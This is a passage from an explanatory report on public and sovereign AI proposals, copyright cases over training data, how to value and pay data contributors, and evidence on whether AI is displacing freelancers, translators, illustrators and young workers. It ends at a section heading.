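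Sieker and colleagues describe two proposals for working together. The Center for Future Generations, a think tank, proposed a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory. The project would do much of its research in-house and collaborate with universities and companies. Daniel Crespo and Mateo Valero proposed an "Airbus for AI", named after the aircraft maker that European countries created together. In the version that Tan and colleagues favour, many national bodies, each run as a public utility, would take part.

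The choice between a single laboratory and separate national bodies matters mainly for control. A single laboratory can concentrate staff and computers, but its members have to agree on where to put it and what to build. National bodies can each serve their own languages and users, but they may go back to duplicating one another's work.

CERN and Airbus are imperfect precedents for a joint AI laboratory. CERN's main accelerator has been the most powerful in the world for well over a decade, while a leading AI model may be out of date within months, so the laboratory would need a large budget every year, not just for initial construction. Airbus sells its aircraft to airlines, but a laboratory that gave its models away would have no income from sales.

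Europe already has a looser version. OpenEuroLLM, a group of 20 European institutions, has more than 10 million hours of chip time on four public supercomputers, enough to run 10,000 chips for about six weeks. This is a serious commitment, but small compared with the largest private training runs. Tan and colleagues call the quality of the consortium's early models unremarkable compared with the best open-weight ones.

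### Public AI and sovereign AI

Sovereign AI is AI capacity located in or controlled from one country, whether or not the public owns it. Mistral's models are sovereign for France because the company is French, but Mistral is a private business. OLMo is close to fully public, but the German government has no control over what OLMo's American developers do next. Apertus is both public and sovereign for Switzerland.

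Sieker and colleagues argue that national computing projects usually involve commercial partners and seldom require any public benefit in return. A government may buy Nvidia's chips, have a local company run them and announce that the country is independent in AI, when it has mainly given more business to the dominant supplier. Sieker and colleagues would prefer that democratic countries share their computers.

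The Public AI Network is more sympathetic to sovereign AI, because a government that stops paying for foreign licences can spend the money on its own systems and staff. Publishing a model's weights can also make countries more independent, because any country can then keep a copy that no foreign company or government can switch off. But a country that only keeps a copy still depends on someone else for the next version.

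### Arguments against public models

Private investors may stop building models if they have to compete with publicly funded ones. Suppose a company must charge $13 for each market report, $10 to run the model and $3 to recover training costs. If a public service charges only $10, a private company with an equally good model will lose money. Sitaraman and Pascal reply that public AI would complement private investment by concentrating on things companies neglect. That is true of a Khmer-language model or one for safety research, but not of a general chatbot meant to keep prices down.

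The public service could charge $13 to compete fairly. But if its weights were open, any hosting company could offer the same model for $10 without having paid for the training, so a government can't easily publish a model and also recover what it spent on development. Private companies already compete with free models from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and investors still fund the leading companies because their models are better. Public models would probably drive out companies that merely copied them and do less harm to those that stayed ahead.

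Another objection is that governments should not run something that answers people's political questions. Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (2026) responded this way to the journalist Ezra Klein, who had proposed a government-developed public option. The newspaper imagined "AI.gov instead of OpenAI". Supporters can point out that people would still be free to use a private model, and that outsiders could inspect an open public one and publish an altered version. The reply is weaker for schools and government offices, where an official may choose the model for everyone. (For ways to keep ministers away from the content, see *Who would hold control, and what can be enacted?*)

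Governments are also slow. Tan and colleagues accept that public technology projects have often gone badly, but cite the internet, GPS and the Hubble Space Telescope as successes. Hubble is an odd choice because it reached orbit years late with a flawed mirror that astronauts had to correct. It was still worth having because no private company was about to launch a better one. An AI model that arrived three years late would have many better rivals. Sitaraman and Pascal mention Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines, which is more relevant because it was fast. But the government mostly paid private companies to develop and make the vaccines, so the programme is better evidence for public funding than for public construction.

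Finally, the money might do more good if the government spent it on access to private models instead of training its own. $500 million a year would buy about 2 million people a $20-a-month subscription to one of the best chatbots. The government could also run an existing open-weight model for the public. At a tenth of a cent per request and 20 requests a day, each person would cost $7.30 a year, so the same budget would serve about 68 million people.

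If the aim is to help people use AI this year, buying subscriptions or hosting an open-weight model is probably the better plan. Supporters of public AI have to argue that the country would be worse off later if private prices rose or companies stopped releasing good weights, and no public institution knew how to build a replacement. Tan and colleagues would attach public conditions to the money that governments already spend on AI, and do not necessarily want new spending. A government could also host open-weight models now while paying a small team to train its own, in case companies stop releasing free ones.

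## Does the public's contribution give it a claim?

A novelist learns that a company trained a model on her books. She could argue that copying them broke copyright law, or that fairness entitles her to part of the proceeds even if the copying was legal. She could also withhold her next book until the company pays, but this works only if the company needs that book.

People and companies often have one of these claims without the others. Charles Dickens's copyrights expired long ago, but if training on human writing creates a debt, his novels helped create it. Reddit wrote almost none of the posts on its site, yet it had enough bargaining power to sell AI companies access to them.

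### Copyright in the US

Training involves copying, because a developer has to store a text before a model can learn from it. American companies that copy without permission rely on fair use, a defence they have to prove. Judges weigh four things: the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it the company copied, and the effect on the work's market.

Two federal judges in California applied this test to generative AI in the same week of June 2025. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup allowed companies to train on books they had bought legally but not to build a library of pirated ones, as JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) explains. He thought many competing books from a model were no more a copyright problem than competing books from schoolchildren who had learned to write well.

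Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria (2025), in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, also ruled for the AI company but rejected that comparison, since one person with a model can produce countless competing works with very little effort. For example, he said a model trained on biographies probably won't hurt sales of Robert Caro's book on Lyndon Johnson, but it could hurt sales of lesser-known Johnson biographies, and then fewer people would write them. He thought this harm, which lawyers call market dilution, would make unlicensed training illegal in many cases.

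Meta won because the thirteen authors who sued it barely mentioned dilution and gave no evidence of it. They argued instead that its Llama models could reproduce snippets of their books, which Chhabria found too short to matter, and that Meta had deprived them of licence fees. Chhabria rejected the second argument as circular, because every unpaid copy deprives the owner of a fee for that copy, so no unpaid use could ever be fair. In a passage that Publishers Weekly quoted, he predicted that plaintiffs "will often win" when they have better evidence about the market, though that prediction does not bind other judges.

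Dilution is an awkward fit for copyright, which belongs to individual authors. If Meta had trained Llama without any one biography of Johnson, the model could have flooded the market just as well. The harm comes from copying thousands of books, and no single author can trace a lost sale to the copying of their own book. The law professor Matthew Sag similarly objects in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) that individual rights are a poor fit for speculative collective harms. Chhabria's answer is to ask what would happen if the law let everyone copy in this way, so the harm from copying all the books counts.

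### The Anthropic settlement

Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over millions of pirated books, and the company settled for $1.5 billion. The *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 20 July 2026) contains the terms. Anthropic will pay about $3,000 for each of 482,460 books, four times the usual minimum award of $750. By April, authors and publishers had filed claims for 91.3% of the books.

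This payment is the largest sum anyone has recovered in an American copyright case, and equals about eight days of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. It covers only past piracy and copying, and gives nobody a share of future profits. Authors can still sue over what the model writes or over anything Anthropic did after August 2025.

Most of the people whose work trained Anthropic's Claude model will get nothing. Anthropic's settlement covers only books registered with the US Copyright Office in time, and the judge turned down requests to widen it, including some from two Italian publishers. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) calculates that each claimed book will bring in about $3,127 after costs, but a publisher whose contract is still in force normally takes half. Bloomsbury expects about $21 million for 14,087 titles. One author complained that a publisher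 would collect half the money for two of the author's books after failing to register three others. Late appeals, mostly over lawyers' fees, may delay the payments.

The settlement shows that copyright can lead to large payments when a company has clearly broken the law. It is weak evidence for a debt to the public, because under Alsup's ruling a company that had bought one copy of each book would have owed the authors nothing.

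### ROSS and OpenAI

In September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, a defunct start-up. ROSS had built a search engine for lawyers to compete with Westlaw, which publishes court opinions with short editorial notes on the points of law in them. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train the system. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, which the contractor graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractor used thousands of Westlaw's notes to write the questions.

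Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc* "an ordinary copyright case". ROSS had used 2,243 of Westlaw's headnotes for much the same purpose as Westlaw, and had advertised itself as a rival. She pointed out that ROSS's system only returned passages from existing opinions and did not generate text.

Rights-holders and their critics disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, sees it as a warning to companies like OpenAI. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies copyright to words when there are only a few ways to express an idea. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw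 Content Fight*, lawyers expect to test the reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately. The reasoning should help a publisher most against a company that trains on its work to sell a substitute, and much less against a general chatbot.

The case also shows that copyright is a poor measure of the public's contribution. ROSS answered questions using about ten million court opinions, which judges had written at public expense. It owed nothing for the opinions because nobody owns them, but it lost the case over a few thousand notes that a private publisher had added.

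Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan will probably give the next important ruling. His court is handling about a dozen combined suits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those of the Authors Guild and the New York Times. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in September the parties asked him to decide the fair-use question without a trial, and that he has accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. OpenAI quotes the US government, among others, in its support (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

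The publishers are suing over 10.8 million works. At the minimum of $750 per work, they would win $8.1 billion, which is less than OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The award could be much lower, because the law can treat a whole collection as one work, or much higher, because judges can award up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement.

Much of the argument before Stein concerns licensing. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights-holders, argues that companies already buy licences for training, so an unlicensed copy costs the owner a sale. Sag replies that companies buy those licences to get access to material or to avoid lawsuits, and that nobody could license the whole internet. His second point is hard to dispute, because a publisher can negotiate a licence but someone who wrote a forum post in 2009 may not remember it.

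If the publishers win, it will not necessarily help people who want shared models, because strong copyright also restricts public laboratories, which have to copy texts to train their models. A public laboratory would have a somewhat better fair-use defence, since judges take non-profit educational purposes into account, but if the defence failed it would have to buy licences on a much smaller budget than OpenAI's.

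### Europe and Britain

EU law has an exception for text and data mining, which means analysing large numbers of works by computer. Anyone may copy works for this purpose if they have lawful access to them, unless the owner has opted out in a form that machines can read. (Research institutions can ignore the opt-out.)

In November 2025 a Munich court limited how far this protects AI companies. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs that ChatGPT reproduced almost intact. The judges held that the model had memorised the lyrics, so its weights contained a copy, and that the exception covers copying a text to analyse it but not keeping it inside a model. A week earlier, however, the High Court in London had held that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, were not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs because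 they did not store them.

The Munich reasoning would mainly help famous authors, because models tend to memorise texts that appear many times in their training data, such as the lyrics of hit songs, and rarely memorise a single forum post.

The EU also requires developers of general-purpose models to respect opt-outs and publish a summary of their training data. Britain, unlike the EU, has no copyright exception for commercial training. Its government proposed one with an opt-out in December 2024, and musicians and authors protested. In March 2026 ministers dropped their preference for it without choosing another plan. A country's copyright law may matter less than where companies train their models. Getty dropped its claim about the training itself because it could not show that any had taken place in Britain, and Japan has allowed most copying for machine learning since 2019.

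### What the training data would have cost

If the law doesn't settle what contributors deserve, the value of their work might. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would have cost to pay people to write the training data for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. Even assuming deliberately low wages, the data would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models.

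Suppose, in round numbers, that a model learns from 10 trillion words and a person can write 1,000 words an hour for $4. Writing the data would take 10 billion hours and cost $40 billion. If training the model cost $400 million, writing the data would cost 100 times as much.

Kandpal and Raffel conclude that paying the people who wrote the data should be the largest expense in making a model. But their estimate measures what the text would cost to replace, which is not the same as its value. Much of the web is repetitive or badly written, and nobody would commission it. If developers had to pay, they would buy far less text and choose it more carefully. Most of the writers also had some other reward, such as a salary or the enjoyment of arguing. The estimate is a good measure of how much work companies got for almost nothing, but not of what they should pay for it.

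Actual licences give lower totals. The prices in the table come from press reports and company statements.

| Deal | Price |
|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI, 2024 | more than $250 million over five years |
| Reddit and Google, 2024 | about $60 million a year |
| New York Times and Amazon, 2025 | $20 to $25 million a year |
| HarperCollins and Microsoft, 2024 | $5,000 a book for three years, half of it to the author |

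Google paid Reddit less than a dollar a year per daily user. HarperCollins's price is about 6 cents a word for an 80,000-word book. At that rate, 10 trillion words would cost over $600 billion, more than any developer could pay. Companies pay well for a small amount of text that is good, recent or legally risky to take, and nothing for the rest.

### Why one contributor is worth nothing and a thousand are worth 100

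Suppose a model is worth 100 if at least 600 of 1,000 identical contributors take part, and nothing otherwise. If any one contributor leaves, the model is still worth 100, so each contributor's marginal value, the amount that would be lost without them, is zero. But if all of them left, the whole 100 would be lost. Splitting the 100 equally gives each contributor 0.1.

In a market, a company pays the marginal value of a contribution. If a contributor asks for 0.05, the company can buy from one of the 400 people it doesn't need, who would rather take 0.04 than nothing. Someone else will accept 0.03, and the price keeps falling until it barely covers the trouble of sending the file. Tap water is cheap for the same reason, even though people need water to live.

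The marginal values add up to zero, so they give no basis for deciding who should get the 100. In practice it goes to the company or, if the company has competitors, to its customers. Fairness arguments therefore start from the joint value. The economist Lloyd Shapley worked out a standard way to divide it. His method treats the contributors as arriving one at a time in random order and gives all the credit to the person whose arrival makes the model work, here always the 600th. Each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being 600th, so their average credit is 0.1.

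That calculation leaves out the company. If it joins the line too, there are 1,001 arrivals, and the company gets the credit whenever at least 600 contributors are already there. That happens in 401 of its 1,001 possible places, so its share is about 40. The contributors share the other 60, or 0.06 each. The company's share is this large because the example treats it as irreplaceable. If several companies could have built the model, its share would be smaller.

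Shapley's method is a way to divide credit fairly, but it doesn't show whether using someone's work creates a debt. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns running it for a day. He denied that someone who had enjoyed listening was obliged to take a turn, because nobody can create a debt by handing out benefits that others didn't ask for. His argument applies less clearly to contributors' posts, because AI companies sent out programs to collect them, which is closer to using a neighbour's workshop than to overhearing their radio.

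The moral claim is stronger when the company uses the work to compete with the person who made it. An illustrator replaced by a model trained on her pictures has a better argument for compensation than a man whose old restaurant reviews helped improve the model's English, because only she has lost income. Her argument rests partly on that loss, though, since an illustrator who lost as much work without having any pictures in the training data would need help just as badly.

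### Refusing to contribute

In the example, 400 contributors can leave without reducing the model's value. If 401 leave, only 599 remain and the model is worth nothing, so a group of 401 could demand nearly all of the 100. Contributors whose individual marginal value is zero can gain bargaining power by refusing together, as workers do when they strike.

Such a group is hard to hold together. If exactly 401 people refuse, the company needs only one of them back, and it would pay that person a great deal. A group of 500 is safer because the company would have to win over 100 of them. But each member would still prefer to stay out and let the others refuse.

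Many website owners try to opt out by listing, in a file on their site, the programs that may not copy it. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, examined a widely used training collection in 2024 and found that, in a single year, owners had put off limits about 5% of all its text and more than a quarter of the text from its most actively maintained sources. But a program can ignore the file, and opting out doesn't affect copies that companies already have.

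An opt-out also doesn't set a price for anyone's work. To set one, contributors need a licensing pool, an organisation that sells permission for all its members at once and divides the money. Songwriters have long used such pools because a radio station can't negotiate with the writer of every song it plays. American competition law makes it risky for independent authors to agree on a price, and the largest songwriters' pool has operated under a court decree since 1941. Nordic countries let a representative organisation license even the work of people who never joined, unless they opt out. In the example, such an arrangement would replace 1,000 competing sellers with one.

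Companies can weaken a contributors' strike by reducing the number of people they need. If a model needs 600 of 1,000 possible contributors, 401 would have to refuse to stop it. If the company can replace half of the 600 with synthetic data, which is training material written by another model, it needs only 300 people, and 701 would have to refuse. Synthetic data is already common. Microsoft trained its Phi models partly on textbook-style lessons written by other models, and models can also train on code and mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check.

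Paid experts also weaken the public's position. Companies hire doctors, lawyers and programmers to write examples and grade answers. Mercor, which recruits them, reported in 2025 that it was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day. So companies do pay for human work when they can't get it for free, but the money goes to a fairly small number of people who agree to help, and the company can hire a different lawyer if one refuses.

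Neither substitute can provide information about yesterday's election or the side effects of a new drug. Contributors probably have the most power when a small group controls recent information that nobody else has, which explains why newspapers, unlike bloggers, get contracts. The drop in questions on Stack Overflow has also reduced the supply of recent information, but nobody organised it, so nobody can offer to end it in return for payment.

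Synthetic data may weaken the public's bargaining power more than its moral claim. The model that wrote the synthetic textbooks learned to write from people, so if those people had a claim on that model, it is hard to see why training another model on its textbooks should cancel it.

### Authors, a nation or everyone

An advantage of paying authors is that some are easy to find. The administrators of the Anthropic settlement sent notices covering 99.5% of the books on its list. But a system that pays only for registered works leaves out most of the people who wrote the training data, and publishers take a large part of the money.

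The publishing analyst Christopher Kenneally argued in Publishers Weekly in 2024 that the payments should go to the public as well as to businesses that own coprights. He compares social media posts to natural resources, which have value mainly in bulk, and wants governments to assert a national interest in them. He cites as precedents Italy, which requires permission and payment for digital uses of its national treasures, including the work of Leonardo da Vinci, and New Zealand. The government and museums there accept a duty to respect Māori treasures when they use AI.

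National claims are hard to enforce abroad. An Italian museum tried to make the German company Ravensburger pay for using Leonardo's Vitruvian Man on a jigsaw, but in 2024 a court in Stuttgart ruled that Italy's law did not apply outside Italy. A country's claim on its own companies is also hard to justify when many of the contributors live elsewhere. English is the most common language in web training data, but people in India, Nigeria and Britain wrote much of it. Bernie Sanders's fund would pay only Americans, mainly because the US has the power to tax the companies.

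The Māori claim has a better basis. A community that recorded its own language can identify exactly what it contributed, and a model of that language would be much worse without those recordings, so the community has bargaining power as well as a moral claim. An American has no comparable claim on a model trained on the whole web.

If the public's claim comes from a common human inheritance, as Furendal argues, it belongs to everyone alive. The yearly $350 billion from Sanders's fund would then be shared among about 8.3 billion people, giving each $42 instead of giving each American $1,020. Forty-two dollars would matter to a family in Malawi but hardly at all to one in Ohio, and only the Ohio family can vote in American elections.

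A claim based on contribution would divide the money differently again. Someone who speaks a language that hardly appears online would get almost nothing, even if they later lost their job to a model. In 2021 and 2022 workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour labelling violent and abusive text so that OpenAI's models could learn to avoid it. Their contribution is much easier to identify than most Americans', but because they were paid, they have no legal claim to anything more.

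## Are the people whose work trained the models losing work?

An illustrator has a stronger claim on the company that trained on her pictures if she has also lost commissions to its model. Researchers have mostly studied people like her on freelance websites, where clients hire for one small job at a time and can quickly stop hiring. Employees are harder to study because, as Brookings explains, their contracts adjust slowly and cover many tasks, including email and meetings. A firm can therefore use a model for some of those tasks without cutting the job.

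### Freelance writing, translation and code

*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) examined 1.4 million job posts on a large freelance site from July 2021 to July 2023. It compared posts for work that ChatGPT could plausibly do with posts for work that needs manual skill. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding had fallen by 21% relative to posts for manual work. Writing posts alone fell by 30%, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), and The Decoder reports that posts for graphic design and 3D modelling fell by 17% after image generators arrived. Hazra and colleagues cite the 21% and 17% declines to argue for protecting creative workers.

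These figures are relative to posts for manual work. If those posts rose by 10% over the same months, a 21% relative fall would mean only about 13% fewer posts for writing and coding. The data also stop in July 2023, so they show how clients reacted to models far weaker than today's.

Freelance translators may have lost more. *AI and Jobs* (2023) compares them with construction designers on the same kind of site and finds that their earnings from translation fell 29.7% after ChatGPT's release. But this figure covers only translation jobs, so a translator who switched to editing on the same site would appear to have lost income even if her total earnings stayed the same.

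Xiang Hui and colleagues found a much smaller effect on Upwork, another large site, where contracts in exposed occupations fell by 2% and earnings by 5%. Freelancers with the best records lost the most, according to INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* (2025).

Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, used newer data on 49,610 Upwork freelancers and their 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They measured each kind of work's exposure as the share of its tasks that would take half the time or less with a language model. Translation scored highest, and audio production was among the lowest. After ChatGPT's release, contracts in the most exposed work fell by about 7% relative to unexposed work, and the gap was 9.6% in the last year of the data. The average freelancer's score was about a third of a translator's, which implies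 a loss of about 2%, close to what Hui and colleagues found.

Siddiq and Zhang also examined what makes clients choose one freelancer over another. They predicted each freelancer's quarterly contracts from their self-description, credentials, reputation on the site and hourly rate, then used Shapley's method to measure how much each factor contributed to the prediction. In the most exposed work, the first three together lost about 7.8% of their importance after ChatGPT's release, while the hourly rate gained 1.1%. Clients also moved towards cheaper freelancers. If a model brings everyone's work up to a similar standard, clients have less reason to pay extra for a skilled translator.

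The main weakness is that Siddiq and Zhang could see only profiles still visible in March 2026. A translator who gave up and closed her account is missing, so the real loss is probably larger. They also saw each person's rate only once, so they can show that clients chose cheaper people but not whether anyone cut their price.

Some freelancers have gained. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises a study by Teutloff and colleagues, which found that demand fell for writing and translation but rose for skilled workers in fields that AI complements, such as machine learning. Beginners in those fields lost work. Stephany (2026), in *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it*, describes a similar split between simple jobs and higher-value contracts. Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) reports that Upwork's own research found freelancers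 doing AI work earn over 40% more per hour than others. But most of those doing AI work already had experience in their field, so a displaced copywriter who switched may not earn that much more.

### What the clients did with the money

*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) covers the buyers' side of these transactions, using records of what firms spent between 2021 and 2025. The records come from Ramp, a seller of company cards and expense software, where Stevens works. More than half of the firms that paid for freelance platforms in spring 2022 paid them nothing in spring 2025. Among the firms that had relied on freelancers most, each dollar cut from freelance platforms was accompanied by about 3 cents of extra spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. Among the firms that had relied on them next most, the figure was 30 cents.

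These numbers probably overstate how much work moved to AI. Stevens selected firms that were hiring freelancers in early 2022, and some of them would have stopped anyway when their projects ended. The heaviest users had already been spending significantly more in late 2021, before ChatGPT existed. And a firm that stops paying freelancers may have hired staff or dropped the project.

If the figures are even roughly right, though, the clients kept between 70 and 97 cents of each dollar they stopped paying freelancers, less any costs Stevens could not see, and the AI companies received the rest. That matters for the argument about ownership, because the freelancers would have lost income but most of the gain would have gone to the businesses that used to hire them.

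### Illustrators and photographers

The evidence on illustrators and photographers comes mostly from surveys. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) reports on a survey by the Association of Photographers, a British professional body. About 600 of its roughly 3,000 members replied, and 58% of those who replied said they had lost work to generative AI. The share among all members could be anywhere from about 12%, if none of the others had lost work, to about 92%, if all of them had. The photographers who replied also reported that their incomes had risen by 10% in a year.

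A January 2026 report by five British creators' groups found that a third of illustrators had lost commissions to AI, according to MLex's *Generative AI leading to new kind of industrial collapse*. Publishers Weekly notes that the groups were campaigning for regulation. Illustrators also usually can't know why a client stopped hiring them.

Earnings figures are also hard to interpret. The Daily Cartoonist (2025) describes a survey in which median earnings rose for full-time illustrators in the US and Britain but fell for part-timers, while more illustrators took jobs outside the field. If the worst-paid full-timers have gone part-time, the full-time median will rise even though nobody is earning more.

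### Translators since 2010

Translators have competed with machines for longer than most of the other groups. Google Translate, which learned from documents people had translated, came out as an app in 2010. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the US and found that translator employment did worse where more people used Google Translate. One of them, writing for Convoco, estimates that about 28,000 fewer translator jobs were created between 2010 and 2023 than would have been otherwise. Meanwhile, the translation industry grew from $33.5 billion to $37 billion.

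Places where people search for Google Translate may differ in other ways, such as having more immigrants or tourists. The researchers tried to correct for this with a statistical method that isolates outside influences on use. The national trend also fits their result. According to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, growth in the number of translators and interpreters nearly stopped around 2010, their pay began to fall relative to the average at about the same time, and more recently the number of translators has fallen. For most of that period, machine translation kept new jobs from appearing but removed few existing ones.

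### Young employees in exposed jobs

Slower hiring is also the main finding of the best-known study of employees, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The study ranks occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do and divides them into five groups.

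Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs. The same calculation gave a gap of 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

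Few of these young people lost a job. Young workers left exposed jobs at a lower rate than before, but firms hired fewer of them. Base pay hardly changed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on how people use Claude, which separates conversations where Claude does the task from those where it helps a person do it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where Claude mostly did the task, and the decline was smaller for older workers. This pattern is the best reason to suspect that AI caused the decline, since higher interest rates would not obviously produce it.

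Critics objected as soon as the first version appeared in August 2025 (Fortune, 2026), and the paper now sets out its own main weaknesses. The table shows how much more slowly employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, at firms with records back to 2018.

| What the comparison allows for | Gap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 points |
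| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points (could be zero) |

Allowing for education halves the gap, from 18 points to 9, but the data do not show which figure is the better estimate. If AI replaces the kind of knowledge that people learn at college, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect, and 18 points is better. If recent graduates are struggling for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, 9 points is better.

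The trend also began too early for generative AI to have started it. Exposed jobs boomed in the pandemic, and their advantage grew by about 13 points by mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points, of which 13 only reversed the boom. The other 17 are harder to explain that way, because the decline continued for more than three years after that reversal was complete.

The most worrying weakness is that the gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, the American Community Survey, a large government survey, shows a gap of about 2 points between the most and least exposed jobs, and the true gap could be zero. ADP's records, which overrepresent large firms and manufacturing, show 13 points for the same period. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues trace the difference between the two sources mostly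 to education, health care and public administration. They add that their estimates became more sensitive to technical choices when they allowed for changes in each firm's overall hiring, the method behind their headline figure in 2025.

Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger also found a decline in junior employment, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026). A 2026 study by Tucker found a broadly similar pattern by age and industry in US government records.

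### Denmark, where researchers know who uses AI

The American payroll data show which jobs AI could affect, but not which firms or workers use it. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) worked with Statistics Denmark to survey people about whether they and their firms used AI. In late 2024 they invited 115,000 people in 11 exposed occupations, including journalists, marketers and software developers. About 25,000 answered, and the researchers linked their answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024.

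They then compared chatbot users with non-users in the same occupation before and after ChatGPT's release. Users earned more, but they already did before the release. Afterwards, users' earnings and hours changed about as much as non-users' did, and the data rule out an average effect larger than 2% in either direction. This held for daily users and for those who said they saved over an hour a day.

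Humlum and Vestergaard found that employment of young people in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, as it had in the United States. But the decline was no steeper at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. This is probably the strongest evidence that something other than AI caused at least part of the gap.

One limit of Humlum and Vestergaard's study is that its data end in December 2024, and models have since become able to finish tasks that take a person a day. Its comparison of chatbot users with non-users would also miss any effect that fell equally on both. Suppose magazines that use chatbots can produce articles more cheaply, and rival magazines have to cut their budgets to match. If journalists at both lose equally, the comparison would show no effect. Humlum and Vestergaard call this the "missing intercept" and think it is small, partly because nearly all the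 non-users they surveyed reported no effect on their own pay. The survey also covered employees, so it would not show what happened to a freelance translator whose client bought a chatbot subscription.

Work inside Danish firms did change. About 17% of chatbot users whose employers promoted the tools had taken on new tasks, such as checking the model's output. Users were also more likely to have changed occupation. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who switched than for other workers, but too few switched to raise the average.

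### The American economy in late 2026

National figures show little sign of mass displacement. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) puts unemployment at 4.0%, though hiring had stalled. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while U.S. employers lay off more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month.

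Counts of layoffs caused by AI depend on what companies choose to announce. Amazon, Salesforce, Allianz and HP have all cited AI for recent cuts, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, because investors may respond better to automation than to weak sales. Others may keep quiet about AI to avoid bad publicity. Layoff counts also leave out graduates who are never hired.

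Goldman also finds that AI is holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. Workers in several of these fields produced a lot of training data.

The labour share offers more support to critics of private ownership. In the third quarter of 2026, employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income the economy generates. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) says 2026 could be the first year the share falls below half since records began in 1929.

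But labor's share of national income had been drifting down for decades before ChatGPT, and pay can rise while its share falls, as in the production example with four times the capital. OpenAI and Anthropic together sell AI at a rate of about $108 billion a year, roughly a third of 1% of national income. Even if every dollar had come out of American pay, those sales would account for only a third of a percentage point of the drop. Chip makers and firms that use AI may have gained more, but the national figure doesn't separate their AI profits from other profits. It also leaves out self-employed earnings, so it misses the freelancers with the clearest losses.

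### More code, but not much more software

Programmers put a lot of code and advice online, and models now write code very well. Whether programmers lose jobs as a result depends partly on whether the extra code turns into software people want.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The developers doubled the number of code changes they proposed, and the share that colleagues later reversed did not rise. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match (reported in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

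A team that releases 30% more software could produce its old output with about 23% fewer people. The firm has no reason to cut anyone if customers want the extra software, but it will eventually need fewer programmers if they don't. The download figures suggest that customers have been slow to take it up. Downloads are only a rough guide, though, because they don't count software that a company writes for its own use, and a new product may need time to find its users.

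The gap between 180% and 30% also suggests that writing code is only part of a programmer's job. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and get the product to customers. As long as people do those tasks, programmers will keep some work, but junior programmers may do less of those tasks.

### Why none of this isolates AI

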